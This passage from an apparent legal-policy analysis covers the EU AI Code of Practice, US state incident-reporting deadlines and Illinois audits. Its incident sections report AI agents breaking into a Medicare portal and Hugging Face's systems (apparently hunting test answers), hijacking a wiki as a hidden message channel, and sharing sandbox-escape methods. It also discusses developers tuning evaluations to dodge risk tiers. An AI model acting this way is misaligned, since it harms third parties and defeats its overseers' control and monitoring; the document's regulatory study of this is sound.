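The wording on risk itself is much looser. Safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. That definition gives a company little more guidance than the word itself, a problem much like the one Diver warned of with lists of factors. The experts also asked for every measure to be interpreted in light of the purpose of limiting systemic risk, which works rather like an anti-abuse standard in tax law.

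### Relying on a code and being presumed to comply

Signing the code gives a developer less than a full safe harbour. Article 55 lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Complying with one creates a presumption of conformity, meaning the law treats the developer as having met its duty, to the extent the technical standard covers it, unless someone shows otherwise. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds the condition that the AI Office must first assess the technical standard as suitable.

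| Route | Who works out the detail | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised technical standard, once published | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A legal presumption that it complies, as far as the technical standard covers the duty |
| Code of Practice | Thirteen independent experts, with approval from the Commission and the AI Board | An accepted way to show compliance |
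| Its own method | The company | An assessment by the Commission of whether the method is adequate |

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both confirmed that the code was adequate, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission has also promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code. It could change this enforcement policy more easily than it could remove a presumption written into the Act.

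Suppose a signatory follows every measure in the code, and a criminal then uses its model in a serious cyberattack. If the measures were a harmonised technical standard, the Commission would have to overcome the presumption of conformity before it could find a breach. Under the code, the company would offer its records as evidence of compliance, and the Commission could still argue that Article 55 required more. The company would still be in a strong position, because the Commission may fine only intentional or negligent breaches, and it would be awkward to call a company negligent for following a text the Commission had approved.

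### Model evaluation, from statute to practice

A developer has to test a new model to find out whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. Article 55 of the AI Act requires a state-of-the-art evaluation, and the code describes what that involves without naming the tests.

The company must make a serious effort to bring out everything a model can do, known as elicitation, for example by giving it tools, more time or further training. This effort must at least match what a likely misuser could manage. Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since they learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer. The code suggests that testers hold a PhD or have three years of relevant experience, and that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must normally run evaluations too. The company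 must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves.

The developer still has to choose the questions, the number of attempts and the score that triggers extra safeguards, and these choices can decide the result. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each laboratory problem on any one attempt. If testers count a problem as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds (a measure known as pass@5), the expected score is about 67 percent. If the company's tier for extra safeguards starts at 50 percent, the model reaches it under the five-attempt test but not under the single-attempt test.

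A developer that wanted to avoid a tier could therefore give its model fewer attempts, much as lessees chose favourable interest rates. The code's demand for strong elicitation counts against this, because a criminal can also try five times. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the code, credits Anthropic with reporting pass@5 results in some of its tests on weapons.

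| When | Who added content | What they settled | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | EU legislators | Developers must evaluate models, including by adversarial testing | The tests, the testers and the effort |
| July 2025 | The independent experts | Strong elicitation, outside evaluators, and 20 business days as a guide | The particular tests and the scores that matter |
| Before each release | The developer | The questions, the number of attempts and the tiers | Whether its choices were good enough |
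| Since August 2026 | The Commission | Its view of whether a developer's evaluations meet the duty | An authoritative reading, which only the Court of Justice can give |

By Kaplow's definition, part of this duty is a rule that the experts wrote in advance, and the rest is a standard. The rule specifies little, however. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might turn the code into its own framework. Parts of the text are placeholders, and METR warned that the example might not fully adhere to the code.

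The requirement for outside evaluators has two exceptions. One lets a company do without them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that didn't want outsiders could offer terms that few evaluators would accept, although it would have to justify the outcome to the AI Office.

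The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. Any model already on the market when the experts published the code can serve as the comparison, even if it never went through the code's full assessment. The exception should spare developers repeated studies of small models that add no danger, but it also gives them a reason to pick benchmarks on which the new model does not outscore the old one.

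### Security

The code's security provisions are more like a rule, because they describe an attacker precisely enough for an engineer to plan against. Article 55 requires only "adequate" protection. The code requires a company to set a security goal that specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include a group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and begin with no access to the company.

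An appendix lists protections for a model's parameters. Companies must keep a register of every device that stores them, encrypt them with at least 256-bit security, and check at least every six months who has access. Staff who could reach unreleased parameters must go through background checks. Some items are flexible, such as the requirement to use certain specialised hardware "as appropriate".

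A company that departs from a listed protection must achieve the same stated objective another way. The list therefore works as a presumptive rule, with the objective as the standard behind it. If one item is impractical for a company's systems, the company can replace it without leaving the code, and the AI Office needs to consider only the replacement.

The experts could be more precise here because many companies already use these protections for other secrets, and because staff face the same security questions every day. In Kaplow's terms, the rule takes little effort to write and people will consult it constantly. Companies also have little reason to design around a threshold such as 256-bit encryption, because slightly weaker encryption gains them nothing worthwhile.

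A detailed code can still miss a weak point. The code lists sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) as protection against a model copying its own parameters out of the company, but it doesn't specify how strong they should be or list them as protection for other companies. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed how important the quality of the isolation is.

None of the security commitment applies if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download. Securing the less capable model would achieve little, but someone has to judge which one that is.

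### Which developers should sign

Article 55 lets companies either follow a fairly detailed code of practice and gain some certainty, or design their own approach and persuade the European Commission that it is adequate. The Commission expects companies that choose their own approach to explain how it meets the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

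Whether a company signs the code depends on how much following it would add to the company's costs, and on how much it would cost to prove compliance another way. The figures below are invented. They assume that a company loses €100 million in fines and forced changes if it fails to persuade the Commission that it complies. The third column gives the added probability of that loss for a company that does not sign.

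| Company | Cost of adapting to the code | Cost of proving compliance another way | Extra chance of failing, and its cost | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already tests much as the code requires | €2m | €3m | 3%, or €3m | The code |
| Careful, with methods unlike the code's | €15m | €3m | 3%, or €3m | Its own |
| Careless, facing a thorough regulator | €15m | €3m | 20%, or €20m | The code |
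| Careless, facing an overstretched regulator | €15m | €3m | 2%, or €2m | Its own |

Large developers that already have safety frameworks and testing teams should usually sign the Code. Small developers with few lawyers should too, since they get a ready-made list of tasks and may send the AI Office less detailed reports. A company that publishes its model's parameters, and so can't watch for misuse, has more reason to consider complying in its own way. But it would still have to satisfy Article 55, because publishing the parameters doesn't automatically exempt it.

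A careless company and a careful one with unusual methods both prefer their own way of complying to the code if the regulator is overstretched. Offering companies this choice separates the two only if the AI Office closely examines those outside the code. When the experts who led the drafting published the chapter, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

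In the bank-capital model of Kotowski and colleagues, the regulator learns from what companies choose. A company's refusal to sign the code can also inform the Commission, so its plan to question non-signatories more makes sense. The Commission learns less from a signature when the company can withdraw at any time, as the code's signatories can.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission later listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and listed xAI separately as a partial signatory. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies the Safety and Security chapter covers, because the experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would owe the systemic-risk duties. Several signatories are small firms that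 probably have no model posing systemic risk.

The leading developers mostly behaved as the example predicts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety frameworks, so the code would have added relatively little to their costs. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Outlook Business reported that xAI objected to the transparency and copyright rules as harmful, and the company now has to show compliance with those duties in another way. Because the three chapters could be signed separately, xAI could accept the one it saw merit in and reject the other two.

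Meta refused to sign the code at all. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The complaint about scope has some merit, because Article 55 doesn't mention independent evaluators. The experts who drafted the code could reply that good evaluation in this field already involves outsiders, so a duty to reflect the state of the art includes using them.

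Meta's complaint about uncertainty is more surprising, since the code was meant to offer legal certainty. But a signatory promises to keep up with a "state of the art" that other companies and researchers keep advancing. If Meta expected the Commission to read that phrase broadly, it might have felt safer with the Act's four short duties.

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their reasons are less clear. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had criticised the code.

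### What the drafting cost, and who shaped it

The direct cost of writing the code was modest. If all thirteen experts had worked on it full-time for nine months, they would have put in just under ten years of work, which would cost about €2 million at €200,000 a year. That is about a tenth of the $20 million assumed earlier for a list of tests. This estimate excludes the time spent by officials and by the companies and campaign groups that commented on the drafts.

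Delay was a more serious problem. Under Article 56, the code was due by 2 May 2025, but the experts finished ten weeks late. The duties began to apply on 2 August, so developers had 23 days to study the final text. The European Commission responded by saying it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith.

Article 56 also gave the companies a reason to cooperate. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules. Developers that disliked parts of the draft had to compare it with the rules the Commission might write instead.

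The industry's influence is hard to measure. When the code appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final text had ten. By the final text, the experts had also dropped key performance indicators, which were measurable targets for checking whether a company was keeping a commitment.

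None of this proves that companies weakened the code. Merging commitments can reduce their number without removing content, and the experts said they had sharpened the reporting commitments in place of the indicators. The experts also took comments from campaign groups and independent specialists. Still, dropping the indicators made the code less precise, which will make it harder for the Commission to prove violations and for careful companies to show compliance.

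### How optional the code is

A company may lawfully refuse to sign the code, but the code still affects it, because the gap analysis compares the company's methods with the code and the company has to explain each difference. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to sign the code or comply with "its three chapters" another way. The Act requires companies to comply with its own articles, not with the code's chapters. The wording is Mätzler's, but if officials think the same way, the alternative route is narrower than Article 55 suggests.

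People outside government use the code as a yardstick too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Safety and Security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations worldwide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba with the code's provisions on outside evaluators, although none of the three had signed the code. An expert witness might make the same comparison in an ordinary negligence case.

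The Act as enacted also lets the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU, according to the Future of Life Institute. The effect on a company that had refused to sign is uncertain. The code might become the accepted reference for everyone while leaving other ways of complying open, or it might leave little room for them.

Some movement in this direction would be useful, because companies and officials need a common starting point. But the experts wrote the code as a voluntary tool, and the European Parliament never voted on its contents. If companies have no other practical way to comply, the detailed choices of thirteen people will bind them almost as legislation would. A company with a better method would also have to spend money defending it. The experts foresaw part of this problem and asked that the code recognise alternatives that are at least as safe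 and more efficient.

### Keeping it up to date

The European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years. The experts had proposed regular reviews, with emergency updates in rare cases. In the earlier example, a list of tests that needed rewriting every quarter cost more than a vague duty. The code avoids that expense because the meaning of "state of the art" changes without amendments. Developers instead bear the expense of keeping track of what the phrase currently means.

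Signatories must sign each updated version of the code separately. A company could accept today's text and decline a stricter one, and it is unclear how the Commission would then treat it. This gives signatories some power over revisions, because a version that the leading developers refused to sign would be little use. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that aims to make the code's application consistent. They may agree there on how to interpret the code long before the text changes, and Meta will have no part in this unless it signs.

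### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and impose fines. Under *Article 101* (European Commission), a fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

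When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under a code. Bertuzzi's report suggests that signatories will receive smaller fines as a result. But the wording would also let the Commission treat a broken commitment as a reason for a larger fine, so signing is most valuable to a company that expects to keep its commitments.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries or joined informal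 talks with the AI Office.

The Commission did not name the recipients. In October, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, from the Swiss news agency AWP, identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to attacks that their models had carried out on other companies during tests. Both companies have signed the Code, but that did not spare them questions after serious incidents. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), published on 11 October, reported that officials were reviewing the answers, including some from Chinese companies, and noted that a request does not establish a breach. Models on the market before August 2025 have a longer transition period, so a company's duties can differ from one model to the next.

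Mätzler's account of 2 December 2026 also describes requests, not penalties. No public report to that date records a fine under Article 101, which is unsurprising after four months.

The Commission prepared for tougher cases in July by adopting *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). To test a model, it can demand access to the source code, parameters and hosting infrastructure, up to the full access that the developer's own employees have. Its decision must specify the means of access and the deadline. A company gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before any fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if it initially finds that the developer has broken the Act.

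These precise procedures enforce vague duties, and they can also produce rules for individual companies. Under Article 93, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with a developer, and the developer may offer commitments. If the Commission makes those commitments binding and the developer breaks them, the July regulation provides for reopening the case. A binding commitment to run a named test before every release would be a rule for that developer alone, written after the Commission had studied its models.

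The earliest fines may be for ignoring a request or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which Article 101 also covers. Officials can usually prove such a failure without deciding what a state-of-the-art evaluation involves. A fine of this kind would make companies answer more carefully, but they would learn little from it about how well they have to test.

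## Deadlines for reporting safety incidents

Legislators have been most willing to write exact numbers into the duty to report safety incidents. California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice each set fixed deadlines for developers to report serious incidents to a public authority, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act itself requires only a report "without undue delay".

### Exact deadlines, inexact triggers

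AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the enacted text of SB 53, which sets California's deadlines. New York's deadlines are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and the EU's are in the safety chapter of its code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

| Text | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
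| SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
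| EU code | Becoming aware of the model's role in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
| EU code | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | The same, for a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code | The same, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |

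Someone still has to judge whether an event counts as "serious" or "critical" before any of these deadlines starts to run. New York settled on its deadline late. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days. The final deal restored the legislature's 72 hours but dropped its further requirement to report a threat that a developer believed was imminent.

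The EU gives a company ten days to report a death but only five to report a cybersecurity breach, so its deadlines do not simply follow the gravity of the harm. A likely reason is that a breach may still be spreading, so an early warning can help. The first report covers basic facts, such as dates, harm and the chain of events, and the analysis of root causes can come later. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days after that.

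California requires much less. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It may amend the report later but does not have to. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report, but only "large" ones face a penalty if they don't.

### One definition, word by word

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Most of the definition concerns harm that has already happened. A developer must report a catastrophic risk that materialises and causes harm. It must also report a loss of control over a model, or theft of or tampering with the model's weights, if this causes death or injury. So if someone steals a frontier model's weights but nobody is hurt,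 the theft is not a reportable incident.

The remaining clause of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control. It does not require an injury, and almost every phrase in it takes judgment to apply.

| Words in the text | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|
| "deceptive techniques" | Whether the model hid what it was doing or only used a route nobody had blocked |
| "against the frontier developer" | Whether it is enough to fool another company's server |
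| "subvert the controls or monitoring" | Whether slipping out of a badly configured test environment counts |
| "designed to elicit this behavior" | Whether "this behavior" means hacking in general or deceiving the developer in particular |
| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | How much more likely a disaster on the law's scale now looks |
| "discovering" | Who in the company has to know, and how much |

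The meaning of "discovering" determines when the reporting period starts. Suppose an automated monitor flags a strange connection on day 1 and an engineer reads the alert on day 3. The security team confirms on day 9 that a model broke into another company's server, and on day 12 the lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. California's 15-day deadline could then fall on day 16, 18, 24 or 27, depending on which of these events counts as discovery. That 11-day range is nearly as large as the 12-day difference between California's deadline and New York's 72 hours.

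New York's wording should start the clock earlier. Its 72 hours can run from the moment the developer learns facts that would justify a reasonable belief, so the developer cannot gain time by prolonging its legal analysis. In the example, that moment is probably day 9 and possibly day 3. But the word "or" links this test to the developer's own determination, so a developer might argue that it can use either starting point. A court would probably choose whichever came first. The EU code also applies where a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

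### Why a rule works better here

A precise deadline takes almost no effort to write, unlike a list of adequate tests. The legislature only has to choose a sensible time limit, which should still be sensible in ten years.

Incidents also happen often enough to make a common rule worthwhile. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Without a deadline, a company has to decide for each incident how long it can reasonably wait before reporting it.

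Developers build and protect their models in very different ways, but they can all report incidents on the same form. SB 53 makes use of this by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal reporting requirement that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that meets the federal requirement then also complies with the state's. A similar arrangement for safety tests would be much harder to make.

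Unnecessary reports also do little harm. Suppose a report costs the developer and the agency $20,000 of staff time in total, and an early warning could prevent a $100 million accident. A report is then worth making if it has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the accident. A badly placed compute threshold can burden a harmless company for years, while an unnecessary report wastes a few days of work. This is a reason to define incidents broadly, which the American states have not done.

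Arnold and Llerena criticise the states' definition on similar grounds. Governments require reports to find out what happened, but a developer often needs a full investigation before it can say whether a model used deception or revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. These triggers also require judgment, but a developer can apply them sooner.

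### Too many reports, or too few

A broad definition of a safety incident could swamp a small agency with reports. OpenAI has searched billions of test and training runs for misbehaviour. If one run in a million looked suspicious, two billion runs would produce 2,000 reports from a single company. The EU code lets companies combine similar incidents in one report, and Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated reports for incidents that don't need an urgent response.

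Under-reporting is harder to fix, because a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages, making about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly address this problem by requiring the state to accept incident reports from the public.

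A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives the company a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI said that its review of past incidents cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, thirty days would cost more than $15 million, and anything the company found could start a new deadline and lead to a lawsuit. SB 53's maximum penalty for a late report is $1 million, and a company that never discovers an incident doesn't have to report it. OpenAI carried out its review for other reasons, since the law gave it no incentive to do so.

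New York's reasonable-belief test does not solve this, because it depends on facts the developer has already learned. A duty to look for incidents, such as the monitoring requirement that OpenAI has asked California to add to SB 53, would solve it. The EU already comes closer to imposing such a duty. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the Commission expects developers to track relevant information continuously, because that information can easily be lost by the time they learn of an incident.

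### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, and it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

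OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

No deadline in the American laws or the EU code clearly applied:

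- **SB 53** was in force, but nobody died or suffered injury, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The deception clause does not fit well either, because the agent exploited an outside server and nothing public shows that it deceived OpenAI. If the breach had qualified, the report would have been due by 27 August.
- **The RAISE Act** had not taken effect. Its 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, but it uses the same definition as SB 53, so the breach would probably not have qualified.
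- **The EU code** sets five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have ended on 17 August. But the agency rated the impact "low", the harm occurred outside the EU, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) describes the model as unreleased.
- **Australia** was still considering whether to require reports of AI-related cybersecurity incidents.

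OpenAI's email would have missed every one of these deadlines, an example of how long a company may wait when no rule sets a limit. Kwon said the company had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. A fixed deadline with later amendments would have required this from the start. Kwon also told the inquiry that mandatory disclosure would set "clear expectations", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By then OpenAI was monitoring its training models in real time, and it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

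Even a timely report under SB 53 might not have reached Australia. The developer would have sent it to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. SB 53 doesn't mention foreign governments or victims. But it does specify who should receive a report, whereas OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took the portal offline five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach four days after that.

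### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face did more damage and got much more attention, but it's still not clear that any law required OpenAI to report it. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and seem to have been looking for the answers. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (IBTimes UK). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that they were its own (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

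The harm clauses of SB 53 did not apply, so the duty to report depended on the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and used stolen answers to complete its test. But the agents may have used every available means without intending to deceive, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

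Arnold and Llerena are most doubtful that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited and nobody got hurt. A reasonable reply is that SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and the agents did both. The clause concerns risk, so the limited damage should not decide the matter. Still, a developer's lawyer could defend either answer, which makes the clause a poor trigger for a 15-day deadline.

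*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) took the firmer view that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and reported that Senator Wiener considered this a mistake. No court has decided whether it did. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

If the law did apply, the start of the reporting period was also uncertain. Counting from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August, the EU code's five-day deadline on 26 July, and New York's 72-hour deadline, had it been in force, on 24 July. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity by its models before it contacted Hugging Face. Each period could therefore have started earlier.

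The most useful report would have been about an earlier episode. According to Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI staff told a security conference that agents had previously turned an internal software tool into a message board and shared ways of breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI found the board, removed it and closed the gaps, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the sharing eventually led to the attack. Under the EU code, this episode would be a near miss, meaning a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies have to include patterns in near misses when they report a related incident, but a near miss alone does not trigger a reporting deadline.

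Küsters argues that the EU's reporting regime probably did not cover the attack either. The AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 applies to developers of models already on it. However, act legal reads the code's reporting duties as covering a model's whole lifecycle, though it is doubtful that the Commission could fine a company for breaking a promise that goes beyond the Act. The agents also ran on two models, only one of them unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on the European market by July, its involvement may have been enough to bring the attack under the regime.

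OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the German wiki. A Commission spokesman confirmed this but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it came "without undue delay". TNW points out that the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it's unclear which of the code's deadlines, if any, applied.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests how much can go unreported. The state alleges that the company had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted. Attorney General Bonta said OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of incidents, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The allegations are unproven, and many of the incidents may have been minor. But if the allegations are true, more than 50 incidents stayed out of public view, and SB 53's definition may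 not have required a report on any of them.

### Eight years of the 72-hour rule

Since May 2018, European data protection law has combined a precise deadline for reporting breaches of personal data with a vague test for which breaches to report. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation has to tell its national regulator about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An organisation that reports late has to explain why. Organisations can supply the details in stages.

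The law firm DLA Piper, which surveys European regulators every year, counted an average of 363 breach notifications a day in the year to January 2025 and 443 a day in the following year. Some of this is over-reporting. In September 2018 the UK's regulator said that its breach line was taking about 500 calls a week, and that roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to its staff that they had nothing to report. A short phone call settled these cases, and an agency that deals with a dozen AI developers could easily offer the same service.

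The figures also show how much reporting depends on what triggers the duty to report. In DLA Piper's survey of January 2025, the Netherlands had about 33,000 notifications and Germany about 28,000, although Germany has more than four times as many people. Dutch organisations had two extra years of practice under an earlier national law, which may explain part of the gap. The two countries probably also interpret "unlikely to put people at risk" differently, since Dutch organisations are unlikely to suffer so many more breaches. A deadline cannot correct for that difference in interpretation.

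Regulators can enforce the deadline itself fairly easily. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late. Cases are harder when the dispute is about when a company became aware of a breach. The Irish regulator decided one in December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. Someone had reported a bug that exposed private posts, and Twitter's American lawyers decided on 3 January 2019 to treat it as an incident. By mistake, nobody told the data protection officer until 7 January, and Twitter notified the regulator the next day. Twitter's European company argued that it had learned of the breach only on 7 January. The regulator held that it should have known by 3 January, because a company cannot extend the deadline through its own poor communication.

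That ruling took almost two years, but it can be applied in many later cases because every organisation faces the same question about when it knew. Frontier developers need not wait for a similar ruling, because New York's new office could issue a regulation that starts the 72 hours when any employee responsible for safety or security has the relevant facts.

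## Independent audits: Illinois's SB 315 and California's 2026 laws

Published frameworks and incident reports leave a state relying mostly on what developers disclose about themselves. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also requires an outside check. Illinois became the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers and the first to require annual independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the change as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

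### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, defines large developers by the same compute and revenue tests as California's SB 53. Each year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act.

Section 10 requires a company to have a safety framework covering the same ten topics as California's. The company must also follow that framework, publish reports on new models, send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, and avoid misleading statements. The auditor therefore checks whether the company kept the commitments in its framework and met the reporting requirements. The Act has no test for whether those commitments were good enough.

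The duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit covers it only if the company's framework includes commitments about incidents. Yet Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal law instead only if that law requires audits of incident reporting.

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing. Those standards cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how safe an AI model should be.

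The auditor's report must cover whether the company "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the company's internal controls. It must also name the audit staff, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain the method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. But the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the report.

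A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. An unfavourable report carries no penalty in itself, though the Attorney General could use it as evidence that the developer did not follow its framework. The Act does not penalise auditors for careless work.

### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed two related bills on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires frontier developers to be audited. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, concerns "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for, qualify for and lose the designation. McNerney's office calls the scheme a voluntary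 framework.

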